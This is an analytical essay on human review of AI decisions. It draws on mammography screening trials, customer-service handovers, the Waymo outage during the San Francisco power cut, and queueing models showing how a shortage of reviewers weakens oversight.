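Checking only the cases where the program and the person disagree saves work but misses the errors they share. In the NHS chest X-ray trial, for example, if the program and the radiologist's report had both missed the same tumor, no expert would have looked at the X-ray again.

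Sometimes no check stronger than expert judgment is possible. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine whether doctors learn if a patient would have recovered. It compares predictions with actual outcomes when these are known and with experts' guesses when they aren't. Keeping the two results separate shows how much of a model's apparent accuracy depends on those guesses.

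## The work that handing over creates

Hospitals and vendors usually express the work that a handover system saves as a share of cases, such as 60% fewer exams for radiologists to read. Cases are easy to count, but the burden on people also depends on how many *minutes* reviewers spend on each case and how much *strain* it puts on them. Decisions can also create *downstream work*, such as a consensus meeting, a recall for more tests or a patient's trip to another clinic, and can leave patients worried for weeks.

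A system can handle many cases and still do badly on every other measure. Suppose a support team receives 100 requests a day, of which 70 are easy and take four minutes each, and 30 are hard and take 20 minutes each. Software then answers 60 of the easy ones. The last column below shows the case where it gets 15 of those wrong, and each of those customers comes back with a problem that takes 20 minutes to fix.

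| | No software | Software answers 60 | Software answers 60, 15 customers return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases people handle | 100 | 40 | 55 |
| Minutes of work | 880 | 640 | 940 |
| Share of cases that are hard | 30% | 75% | 82% |

In the last column, the team handles 45% fewer cases but works 7% longer. The 60 easy requests used to take 240 minutes, so 12 returning customers are enough to use up the time saved.

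In breast screening, too, a large cut in the number of readings can save little time. Tomosynthesis, which produces a stack of images through the breast, takes radiologists about twice as long to read as an ordinary mammogram. Dahlblom, Dustler and colleagues (2025), in *Workload reduction of digital breast tomosynthesis screening using artificial intelligence*, simulated a plan for 14,772 Swedish women. Two radiologists would read the tomosynthesis images of the 30% of women with the highest AI scores, and one would read a simpler flat image for everyone else. Based on their counts, the plan would need 35% fewer readings than having two radiologists read an ordinary mammogram for every woman, but only about 5% less reading time. It would find 122 cancers instead of 95, which may well justify adopting it even though it saves little time.

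### The Córdoba trial's results

Elías-Cabot and colleagues published the results of the Córdoba trial, AITIC, in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the trial included 31,301 women screened between March 2022 and January 2024. It assessed every exam twice, once by standard double reading without AI and once by the AI strategy, in which radiologists read only exams that score above 7.

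| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Exams cleared with no reader | 0 | 19,917 |
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers detected | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Recall rate | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| Healthy women recalled, as a share of all women | 4.2% | 4.8% |

The AI strategy cut readings by 63.6% and found 30 more cancers. It also recalled about 220 more women, of whom about 190 were healthy.

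The researchers had decided in advance that they would accept a relative difference in the recall rate of at most 5%. The rate rose by 14.8%, so the AI strategy failed the test of *noninferiority*, meaning that the trial did not show it to be acceptably close to standard reading on recalls. (One news report, Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, says that the recall rate did achieve noninferiority, which is a mistake.)

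The extra recalls came almost entirely from ordinary digital mammography. Among the 17,333 women who had it, the AI strategy cut readings by 62.1%, found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and raised the recall rate by 1.3 percentage points. Among the 13,968 women who had tomosynthesis, it cut readings by 65.5%, while cancer detection and recalls hardly changed. Whether a hospital finds more cancers and recalls more women would therefore depend on which machines it owns.

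Standard reading found 24 cancers that the AI strategy missed, and the AI strategy found 54 that standard reading missed. The software had cleared 11 of the 24, nine of them in tomosynthesis exams. Radiologists had read the exams for the other 13 with the software's help, so more than half of the 24 were missed after a handover. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software, compares the 11 with the 54 in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026). The fairer comparison is 24 with 54, which still favors the AI strategy. The company also notes that regulators have not approved the software for clearing exams without a radiologist.

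Neither number includes cancers that both strategies missed, and OncoDaily notes that the paired design could not assess interval cancers. The trial also measured workload in readings, not minutes, so reading time may have fallen by less than 63.6%.

### Why recalls matter so much

*How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) estimates how radiologists in Norway's screening program spend their time. The program screened about 247,000 women in 2024. The researchers allowed one minute for each of the two readings, five minutes of a consensus meeting with an average of 2.5 radiologists, and an hour of one radiologist's time for each woman recalled. They counted a man-year as 180 working days of seven hours.

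On those assumptions, reading took 6.5 man-years of radiologist time, consensus 2.9 and recall assessment 6.2. Assessing the 3.2% of women who were recalled took nearly as much time as reading everyone's mammograms twice.

Replacing one of the two readers with AI would halve the reading time, saving about 3.3 man-years. But if the recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, recall assessment would take 4.6 more man-years (10.8 instead of 6.2), which is more than the reading time saved.

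Removing one reading saves one minute per woman screened, and each recall takes 60 minutes, so one extra recall for every 60 women cancels the saving. One in 60 is about 1.7%, and adding that to the current recall rate of 3.2% gives a break-even rate of about 4.9%. The calculation in man-years gives the same result. Recalls take 6.2 man-years at the current rate, or about 1.9 for each percentage point, so a rise of about 1.7 points would use up the 3.3 man-years saved on reading.

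That threshold depends on the assumptions. Hovda and colleagues rounded the reading time up to avoid underestimating it. With their measured average of 41 seconds, the break-even rate falls to about 4.3%. It also falls to about 4.3% if reading takes a minute but AI raises the share of exams that go to consensus from 7.2% to 10%, because the extra consensus work would take another 1.2 man-years. Dahlblom and colleagues describe an example clinic where each reading takes 40 seconds and a radiologist can see 20 recalled women a day, or about 24 minutes each. With those times, the break-even rate is 6.0%. A program should measure how long its own recalls take before relying on any of these figures.

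An increase in the recall rate to 5.5% is a hypothetical scenario. Hovda and colleagues say prospective studies suggest no change or a modest rise in recalls. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that readings in the MASAI trial fell by 44% without an increase in false positives. Córdoba's recall rate did reach 5.5%, but it started at 4.8%.

Applying Córdoba's percentages to Norway's workload gives a rough idea of what clearing exams could save in Norway. The rows below are illustrative and in man-years. All but the first two assume that the remaining exams take no longer to read than the average exam does now.

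| | Reading | Consensus | Recalls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway in 2024 | 6.5 | 2.9 | 6.2 | 15.6 |
| AI replaces one reader, recall rate 5.5% | 3.3 | 2.9 | 10.8 | 17.0 |
| Córdoba's overall changes: readings down 63.6%, recalls up 14.8% | 2.4 | 2.9 | 7.1 | 12.4 |
| Córdoba's mammography changes: readings down 62.1%, recall rate up 1.3 points | 2.5 | 2.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 |

If Norway had Córdoba's overall results, it would save about 4.1 man-years of reading and add about 0.9 man-years of recall work. But Norway screens with digital mammography, where Córdoba's extra recalls were concentrated. With the mammography results in the last row, Norway would add about 2.5 man-years of recall work, more than 60% of the time saved on reading.

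Both illustrations use results from the Córdoba program, which works differently from Norway's. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, an earlier study of the Córdoba program, reports that either radiologist alone can recall a woman. In Norway, a consensus meeting would dismiss some of the extra suspicions before they became recalls, which would reduce the recall work and increase the consensus work. The table leaves the consensus work at 2.9.

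The remaining exams would probably take longer to read. In Norway the median reading took 25 seconds and the average 41, so a minority of slow exams takes up a large share of the time, and software is more likely to clear the quick ones. Norway would lose time if the remaining exams took more than about 2.4 times as long as an average exam, based on Córdoba's overall results, or about 1.6 times as long, based on the mammography results.

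Even if AI halved the reading of screening mammograms, it would free only about 4.5% of radiologists' time at Norway's breast centers. That reading takes up about 9% of their work, because they also treat women with symptoms and do other imaging. Hovda and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of AI in screening may be finding more cancers, not saving labor.

### What an extra recall buys

If the AI strategy's main benefit is finding cancers, it is unfair to count its extra recalls only as a burden. In Córdoba, 13.2% of recalled women had cancer under both strategies, so the extra recalls found cancer about as often as the recalls the program already considered worthwhile. The program made roughly seven extra recalls for each extra cancer. The noninferiority test for recalls also looks harsh. If the share of recalled women with cancer stays the same, a strategy that finds 15% more cancers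 has to recall 15% more women, so it will fail a test that allows only a 5% increase in recalls.

Swedish prices show what the exchange might cost. In *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025) put one reading at €2.70, the AI license at €1.90 per woman and a recall at €371. A recall costs as much as 137 readings, whereas in Norway it took as much radiologist time as 60, presumably because the Swedish price also covers equipment and other staff. At these prices, Córdoba's results imply that for every 1,000 women, the AI strategy saves about €3,400 on readings but spends about €2,600 on extra recalls and €1,900 on the license. The net cost is about €1,100, and the program finds roughly one more cancer.

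Lyth and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for a different plan, in which one radiologist reads low-risk exams and two read the rest. Over the years of screening, the license cost almost exactly as much as the plan saved on readings. The plan still saved about €59 per woman overall, because finding cancers earlier made treatment cheaper. Their model assumed the recall rate would not change.

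It also assumed that every extra cancer found at screening would otherwise have appeared later as an interval cancer, which is doubtful for some of the cancers in Córdoba. The AI strategy found 10% more invasive cancers but 35% more carcinomas in situ, in which the abnormal cells have not spread into surrounding tissue. Some of these would never have harmed the woman, though the trial cannot show how many, and finding a harmless one means a recall, a biopsy and perhaps surgery for no benefit.

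The most detailed argument for AI-assisted reading comes from a British simulation. In *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, Hill and Roadevin (2026) modeled women from age 50 until death, using accuracy results from a Swedish trial of AI. They included the cost of follow-up tests and the quality of life lost to false alarms. Among 100,000 women, replacing one of two readers with AI raised the number of cancers found at screening from 4,621 to 4,840 and lowered deaths from breast cancer from 1,545 to 1,506. It also saved £31 per woman.

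The financial saving depends on an unusually high staff cost per reading. Hill and Roadevin put this cost at £25.11, about ten times the Swedish figure, and the AI's license and running costs at £5.91 per exam. At the Swedish figure, removing a reading would save less than the AI costs. The reduction in deaths doesn't depend on the cost of a reading, but the health gain is small, averaging less than two hours of healthy life per woman invited.

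The same model shows that finding more cancers doesn't always justify the extra work. Keeping both readers and adding AI as a third found slightly more cancers still, but it cost over £317,000 per year of healthy life gained, far above the researchers' limit of £20,000.

A model that adds up lifetime costs also can't show whether a hospital has enough staff. Savings on cancer treatment ten years from now do not give a clinic more radiologists to see recalled women this month, and if the clinic falls behind, those women wait longer for a diagnosis. They may be frightened while they wait, and about seven in eight of the women recalled in Córdoba did not have cancer.

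### Work that falls on patients

A handover can create work for people whom a hospital's workload figures leave out. An early example comes from Thailand, where Google tested software that screens retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020).

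Before they had the software, nurses took the photographs and emailed them to an eye specialist, who was usually off-site. They sent normal-looking images in batches, and results typically came back in one to two weeks. Beede and colleagues report that nurses could often see that an image was abnormal but could not judge how severe the disease was. The software offered an immediate answer.

The software rejected images that were not clear enough, to protect its accuracy. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and MIT Technology Review reported in April 2020 that it rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses sometimes spent time retaking or editing images, and were frustrated when they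 saw no sign of disease in a rejected one. The software ran on remote computers, so slow internet connections caused further delays. One nurse described screening only ten patients in the first two hours of a day, though people had been waiting since 6 a.m.

Under the old arrangement, images were sent to the specialist, but now patients whose images were rejected had to travel. A stricter quality threshold would have lowered the software's error rate on the cases it kept while making more patients travel. Neither selective risk nor a count of specialists' readings would have measured that extra travel. Letting the specialist look at rejected images first, as before, might have spared some patients the trip.

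A total count of referrals can easily hide this burden, as a later Thai study shows. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* covers 7,651 patients screened between December 2018 and March 2020. The program referred 2,412 of them (31.5%) for eye disease, poor vision or images that the software could not grade. An evaluation should report these groups separately, because a referral for disease may save someone's sight while one for a blurred photograph may achieve nothing. It should also report how far patients had to travel. Specialists in this study also checked every image as a safety measure, so the software did not yet save them any readings.

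### When only the hard cases are left

Removing easy cases may also make each remaining hour of work more tiring. A blog post at tianpan.co argues that if software answers the easiest 65% of customer service requests, staff spend all day on the hardest 35%, with no simple ones in between to recover on. Customers who reach a person are also angrier, because the software has often already failed to help them. A Deloitte manager makes a similar point in Outsource Accelerator's *AI adds burden on customer service agents, experts warn*, describing support teams facing one "edge case" after another.

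The argument is plausible, but the numbers supporting it come mostly from consultants and industry surveys. For example, Outsource Accelerator cites research by the consultancy Gartner in which 60% of workers did not want to take on more complex tasks. That figure measures workers' preferences, so it doesn't show how they are affected when software removes the easy work.

The best research evidence comes from Taobao, an online marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an August 2024 experiment with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba randomly chose 302 workers to supervise an AI agent that handled some standardized requests. These workers still handled all other chats themselves, and the other 345 workers had no AI agent.

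People took over 65% of the 11,069 chats that the AI agent started. Wang and colleagues matched each AI chat with a similar one that a worker without the AI had handled from start to finish.

| What happened to the AI's chat | Share of AI chats | Length of chat | Customer rating, out of 5 | Customers who came back within a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished it alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | −0.86 | no clear change |
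| Software handed it over because the AI couldn't solve the problem | 44.1% | +19.1% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Worker stepped in first | 12.3% | +9.5% | −0.52 | −3.2 points (weak evidence) |
| Software handed it over because the customer was frustrated | 8.6% | +40.8% | −0.93 | +6.0 points |

Wang and colleagues took their percentages for chat length directly from a logarithmic scale. After exact conversion, the chats with frustrated customers were about 50% longer, and those the AI finished alone were about 48% shorter.

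Workers solved the technical problems about as well as if they had handled the chat from the beginning, but did much worse with frustrated customers. After taking over, they sent frustrated customers an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 in technical handovers, and were less active in asking for information and offering solutions. Wang and colleagues think workers put in less effort when a chat seemed beyond saving. The software tended to hand these chats over late, after frustration had built up, whereas workers who stepped in on their own did so earlier and got better results.

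Some of the gap probably comes from how the researchers sorted the chats. A chat counted as an emotional handover only if the customer had become frustrated or doubtful, while the matched chats included customers who stayed calm. Random assignment of workers doesn't remove that difference. The extra length also includes the time the customer spent with the AI, and workers usually had about three chats open at once, so it doesn't measure how many minutes workers spent. The customers certainly spent longer, though, and the share who had to get in touch again was 6 percentage points higher among the frustrated ones.

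Alibaba's pay rules show why counting cases matters to workers. Workers received the same pay for a chat the AI was eligible to handle, whether the AI finished it or they had to take over. A worker who happened to get more of the frustrated customers would do harder work for the same pay.

The experiment does not test what happens to people who receive only hard cases. The AI was eligible for fewer than 6% of chats, so the workers still had a normal mixture of other requests. Their ratings on those other chats rose slightly, by 0.09 points, apparently because they switched away from them less often. Wang and colleagues warn that specialists who handled only handovers might become emotionally exhausted and lose skills, but they did not measure either effect.

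Surveys and interviews suggest that workers are under more strain after AI is introduced, though none isolates the cause. Lee (2026) reports in *S. Korea* that a trade union research institute surveyed 168 Korean call center workers in late 2025. By their account, complaints averaged 10.1 a day after their employers introduced AI, up from 8.6 before, and 60.8% said their working conditions had worsened. Complaints could have risen because the AI annoyed customers or because it left workers the harder calls, or workers may have underestimated how many they used to get. *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (2025) describes interviews with 13 workers at a power company's call center, where AI assisted with calls but did not take over the easy ones. The workers said it relieved them of typing and memorizing but added other burdens, including psychological ones.

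Content moderators, who decide whether to remove material from online services, may face the harshest version of the problem because their hard cases can be violent or disturbing. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) measured the mental health of 166 moderators recruited in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. They reviewed material that a person or an automated system had already flagged for possible removal. Their answers can show how hard that work is, but isolating the effect of AI would require a comparison with moderators who also see ordinary posts.

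Liu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout*, found that radiologists who used AI more were more likely to report burnout, especially if they had heavy workloads. The survey took place at a single time, so it can't establish whether AI caused the burnout or overworked departments were quicker to adopt AI. *Radiologist burnout* argues that reading many normal exams helps radiologists remember what normal anatomy looks like, so easy cases may be useful as well as restful.

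As a remedy, the post at tianpan.co recommends sending people some of the easier requests that software could have answered. In the invented support team, returning 15 easy requests would add an hour to the team's 640 minutes and cut the share of hard cases from 75% to 55%. The post includes no experimental evidence that this helps. An employer could test it by randomly assigning some workers a mixed queue and others only hard cases, paying both groups by the hour, and comparing their errors on equally hard cases, their sick days and how many of them quit.

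## What happens when reviewers run short

Evaluations often report the share of cases that a system hands over, but reviewers' workload also depends on how many cases come in. A system that hands over 9% of its cases sends reviewers nine when it gets 100 and 18 when it gets 200. Reviewers' hours don't grow with the number of cases, so a system that ran smoothly in a small pilot can hand over more cases than reviewers can handle once it becomes popular.

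### One reviewer and a queue

Suppose one reviewer can handle 12 cases an hour, or one every five minutes on average. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue,

average hours from arrival to answer = 1 / (cases reviewed per hour − cases arriving per hour).

If a system handles 100 tasks an hour and hands over 9% of them, nine cases reach the reviewer each hour. When the reviewer can finish 12 an hour, a case takes an average of 1/(12 − 9) hours, or 20 minutes, including 15 minutes waiting in line and five minutes in review.

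| Tasks per hour | Handover rate | Cases arriving per hour | Reviewer busy | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 9 | 75% | 20 minutes |
| 122 | 9% | 11 | 92% | 1 hour |
| More than 133 | 9% | More than 12 | 100% | grows without limit |
| 200 | 4.5% | 9 | 75% | 20 minutes |

A 22% increase in tasks triples the time to an answer. At 100 tasks an hour, the reviewer is free a quarter of the time. If a manager fills that time with other work, the reviewer has no time to catch up when several cases arrive together.

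At 200 tasks an hour and the old 9% rate, 18 cases would arrive each hour and the reviewer would finish 12, so the backlog would grow by six an hour. To keep the average time at 20 minutes, the software could hand over only 4.5% of tasks. It would then decide nine cases an hour that were too uncertain for it to decide under the old rule. The alternative is to keep the 9% rate and hire a second reviewer. If both reviewers take cases from the same line, the average falls to about 11 minutes, because neither sits idle while a case waits for the other.

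The model assumes that cases arrive randomly and independently, at a steady average rate. It also assumes that review times vary widely around an average of five minutes, that the reviewer never takes a break or slows down, and that every case stays in line until it gets an answer. The assumption about review times is pessimistic for some jobs. If every review took exactly five minutes, the average time to an answer would be 12.5 minutes instead of 20.

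Assuming that cases arrive independently is usually too optimistic. If the same nine cases an hour came in batches of three, the average would double to 40 minutes. Longer surges cause delays that continue after they end. Two hours at 200 tasks an hour and a 9% handover rate would add about 12 cases to the backlog. When the load returned to normal, the reviewer would reduce the backlog by only three cases an hour, so clearing it would take about four more hours.

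One event can also add to reviewers' work in several ways at once. Suppose an unfamiliar kind of attack hits a fraud-detection system. The number of tasks rises from 100 to 150 an hour, the software sends 18% of them to reviewers instead of 9%, and each review takes 7.5 minutes instead of five. Review work then rises from 45 minutes an hour to more than 200, which would require at least four reviewers.

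### When nobody answers

A system needs a rule for what to do when a reviewer doesn't respond. It can wait, stop in a state its designers consider safe, or act without an answer. Each option can look harmless in a test with one case and an idle reviewer.

A coding agent can usually wait for approval without doing damage, but circumstances can change while it waits. If an agent asks to overwrite a file and its user approves an hour later, another agent may have edited that file in the meantime. A test in which the user replies immediately wouldn't reveal whether the agent checks the file again before overwriting it.

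Stopping is safe only if the surroundings allow it. When Claude Code denies an action because nobody is present, the task usually goes unfinished. But a driverless car that stops in a traffic lane may block an ambulance, and 50 cars that stop at the same time may block a district. Designers can learn little about how a mass stop would play out by testing one stopped car on an ordinary street.

If software acts before a reviewer answers, it ends up deciding cases it had handed over. Suppose the software in the queue example makes its own decision after 30 minutes, while overdue cases stay in the reviewer's line. Under the model, at 100 tasks an hour, e^(−3 × 0.5), or 22%, of handed-over cases are still unanswered at that point. At 122 tasks an hour, the share is e^(−1 × 0.5), or 61%. The maker could still advertise a handover rate of 9%, but people would decide only 7% of all tasks in time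 at the lower load and 3.5% at the higher one. The software would decide the rest of the handed-over cases, which are the ones it was least sure about.

Mistakes of this kind belong to L, the term for late and missing answers in the formula for whole-system error. An evaluation will measure L as zero if its reviewers respond at once. To measure L properly, an evaluator has to send more requests than the reviewers can handle, or remove some reviewers, and then track what happens to the cases left over.

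### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Driverless taxis run by Waymo froze mid-ride across the city and disrupted traffic (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*).

When a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, Waymo's cars sent so many confirmation requests at once that a backlog formed, and in some cases the late answers added to the congestion, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request a confirmation check before they go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Human "fleet response" agents answer the cars' questions, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*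 (2025). Waymo eventually paused the service, directed its cars to pull over, and returned them to their depots in waves.

Even a car that seldom asks for help can contribute to such a spike. Suppose a car asks for help at one dark signal in 50. A fleet that meets ten dark signals on an ordinary day would then make one request every five days. If it met 7,000 in a day, it would make 140 requests, many of them within a few hours. The power cut gave many cars the same reason to ask at the same time, which violates the queue model's assumption that requests are independent.

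Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Its remedy is to give the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". In the queue example, that corresponds to lowering the handover rate from 9% to 4.5%. Waymo doesn't list adding remote staff among its steps.

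Whether fewer checks are safe depends on how often the staff had stopped a car from making a mistake. If they nearly always confirmed what the car was about to do, the checks added delay and little safety. Waymo's account doesn't include that figure, the number of requests, how long the answers took or how many cars got stuck. The count of 7,000 crossings can't replace these figures, since a car that blocked an intersection for ten minutes and then crossed may count as a success.

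There is little evidence from city officials. Hoodline (2025), a local news site, reports that they sharply criticized the stalled cars. Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of disabled traffic lights, and notes that the city's emergency department had advised residents to stay home. These accounts don't show how much of the congestion the cars caused.

Another problem, described in a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, is that some of the stopped taxis were blocking others, so clearing a street could require moving particular cars first. Remote staff who answer requests in order of arrival might spend their time on a car that has nowhere to go. The commentary suggests that a system that treats every car as independent may struggle with this. A test of one car and one operator wouldn't show the problem.

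### A company short of attention

Reviewers can also be scarce on ordinary days. Anthropic's October 2026 study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues), reports that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. It concludes that human attention is now the bottleneck for what the agents produce.

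Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. With that split, doubling the agents' speed would shorten a session by 10%, while doubling the speed of people's responses would shorten it by 40%.

The 80% figure is weaker evidence of a shortage than it looks, because elapsed time may include a user's lunch break, and an agent may be waiting for its next instruction rather than an answer to a question. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, also notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent may cost the company very little. The figure would be more useful for assessing safety if the study had separated requests for approval from other pauses and reported what happened to unanswered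 requests.

The study's estimates of reading time show the shortage more clearly. Hochstein gives the hours a person would need to read one week of their agents' output, at 250 words a minute:

| Department | Hours of reading per week |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

An engineer who spent a full 40-hour week reading would get through less than a tenth of the text, which is about 6.4 million words and would take 424 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The table shows that no person has read most of what the engineers' agents produce. It is a poor estimate of how long proper review would take, because nobody needs to read every word an agent writes and some passages deserve a slower reading. Readers learn little from a company calling such work "supervised" unless it also explains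 how people choose what to read.

The agents don't help much with that choice. Hochstein quotes an engineer who compares them to children who ask for help opening a juice box as urgently as they would for a cut finger. In the queue example, suppose one of the nine cases each hour is urgent and the reviewer always takes urgent cases next. Urgent cases then get an answer in about nine minutes on average and the others in about 21, compared with 20 minutes for all cases in a single line. Putting urgent cases first helps more in a crisis. At 200 tasks an hour and a 9% handover rate, with two urgent cases among the 18, the urgent ones would get an answer in about 11 minutes on average, while the line of ordinary cases would grow without limit.

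This works only if something labels the urgent cases correctly. Anthropic's employees have built tools to do this, including an agent that sorts the requests of other agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that managing agents in this way took up 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions, up from 10%. A sorting agent adds a second handover rule after the first. If it puts a dangerous request at the bottom of the list, the effect may be the same as if the original agent had never asked, so an evaluator has to measure the sorting agent's misses too.

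### The price of a reviewer's time

Sorting cases by urgency changes the order in which people review them. When more cases arrive than people can ever review, someone also has to decide which ones to leave to the AI system.

Suppose six cases come in, and sending each to a reviewer would raise the chance of a right answer by 40, 30, 20, 12, 8 and 3 percentage points. If reviews cost nothing and the reviewer has time for all six, they are all worth sending. If there is time for only three, the reviewer should get the cases worth 40, 30 and 20 points. A seventh case worth 15 points should stay with the machine, because sending it would displace one worth 20. The *shadow price* is the gain a case must exceed to be sent, which here is between 15 and 20 points. It is zero when the reviewer has time to spare.

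Adding this shadow price, λ, to the earlier cost rule lowers its threshold to 1 − q − c/w − λ, where q is the reviewer's error rate and c/w is the cost of a review relative to that of a mistake. For the reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time, a shadow price of 15 percentage points lowers the threshold from 65% to 50%.

When each person or model has a fixed long-run share of the tasks, the most accurate policy assigns each task to whichever has the highest expected accuracy after subtracting a penalty set for that person or model. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) prove this in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*.

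Nobody knows the right prices in advance, so Wu and colleagues estimate them with a "virtual queue", a running count of how far each person or model is above its share. If a person's share is 10%, each task they receive raises their count by 0.9, and each task that goes elsewhere lowers it by 0.1, though never below zero. The price is the count multiplied by a constant. With a constant of 0.1, one handover raises the person's price by nine points, and nine tasks that go elsewhere bring it back down.

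The virtual queue counts tasks rather than hours, so if the number of tasks doubles, a person with a 10% share gets twice as many cases an hour. The problem in the queue example therefore remains unless someone lowers the share. The policy also treats the share as a target rather than a ceiling. If a person with a 10% share is better than the machine on only 5% of tasks, they still get the full 10%, which makes the system less accurate. The method also assumes that the right answer becomes known after every task, which is seldom true of the cases a machine keeps.

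### Limits for a whole team

A team needs a rule for which cases each reviewer gets, as well as how many. Sending each case to the best available person can use up the strongest reviewers' time on cases that others could handle. For example, if two fraud analysts have time for one alert each, the stronger analyst might be given an easy alert that arrives first, leaving a harder one for the other analyst.

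| Chance of being right | Alert A | Alert B |
|---|---|---|
| Senior analyst | 95% | 90% |
| Junior analyst | 90% | 60% |

The senior analyst is better at both alerts. If A comes first and goes to the senior analyst, the junior one gets B, and the team can expect 0.45 errors. Giving A to the junior analyst and B to the senior one lowers that to 0.20.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem for whole sets of alerts. One model estimates how likely each alert is to be fraud, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly. A solver then looks for the assignment that minimizes the total cost of errors while keeping every analyst within their own workload limit. In tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, the method lowered the cost of errors by 8.4% on average.

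In Alves and colleagues' system, the operator sets how many alerts each analyst can receive while the system is running, so an analyst can take a day off without anyone retraining the models. They also train the fraud model separately from the assignment rule, so that it doesn't specialize in the cases it is likely to be assigned. But because the limits are based on the number of alerts, two analysts with 50 alerts each may have very different workloads. The calculation also doesn't include how long an alert waits.

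### A threshold that moves with the line

The system in *To Defer or Not to Defer* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) accounts for waiting time when deciding whether to hand a case to a reviewer. It receives a penalty for each wrong answer the machine gives, each review, and each time step a case spends in line. Before handing over a case, it compares the expected penalty for the machine's answer with the combined penalty for a review and the extra waiting that adding the case to the line would cause.

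A simplified version shows how far the threshold can move. Suppose we assign a penalty of 100 to a wrong answer, 10 to a review, and 1 per time step to each case in the line. The reviewer finishes a case every two steps on average, and no further cases arrive.

| Cases already waiting | Cost of the new case's wait | Total cost of handing over | Hand over if the machine's chance of being right is below |
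|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 12 | 88% |
| 9 | 20 | 30 | 70% |
| 29 | 60 | 70 | 30% |

If more cases are on the way, the thresholds are lower still, because each new case also delays the ones behind it. When the line reaches its maximum length, the system stops handing over cases and accepts the machine's answers. This is a reasonable way to minimize the penalties in the formula, but it may not be acceptable if the formula leaves out the harm a wrong answer can do. A fixed penalty of 100 per error, for example, would poorly represent the harm a coding agent could do by deleting a database.

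The system also has to learn how reliable the machine is, and it learns only from the cases people review. If the machine's first two reviewed answers at some confidence level were right, a naive system might estimate its accuracy there at 100%, stop handing over such cases, and never get the reviews that would correct the estimate to the true figure of 70%. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by starting from a pessimistic estimate that rises as reviews come in. The system therefore sends people more cases when it is new, so a hospital or company that adopted it would need the most reviewers at the start.

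In one of the tests, on 50,000 medical exam questions, taking the line of waiting cases into account mattered a great deal when experts couldn't clear each case before the next one arrived, and made no difference when they could. The experts in the model always give the right answer, however long the line, so the tests can't show what happens when a growing backlog makes people hurry.

### Reviewers who tire

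People's accuracy can change during a shift, and two of the newer methods try to track this. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) assume that a reviewer's accuracy rises to a peak and then declines as they work through cases. One of their example curves starts at 90% accuracy, rises to 100% and then falls toward 70%. If the machine is 80% likely to be right about a case, the case should go to that reviewer near the peak but not at the end of the session.

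Because reviewers tire, handing over a case early can hurt their later work even when nobody is waiting. A morning case worth two points brings the reviewer closer to the point where fatigue lowers their performance, and may make them worse at an afternoon case worth 30. The method learns to account for this while keeping the share of cases sent to people within a chosen range. In its tests, people and the machine together were more accurate than either alone at every split of the cases tested.

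That result depends heavily on how the reviewers were simulated. Their chance of an error depends on how many cases they have already seen, not on how hard the picture is. Real reviewers tend to be worse at the cases a machine finds hard. The simulated reviewers also don't recover during a session, so the tests can't show whether a break would help as much as a better handover rule.

In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) describe a system that adjusts what it sends a reviewer based on whether the reviewer's recent answers were right, without assuming a particular curve. This lets it adapt to someone who tires before lunch and improves afterward. They cite a study by Alshabibi and colleagues of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity was 82.7% early in the morning and 71.7% late in the morning.

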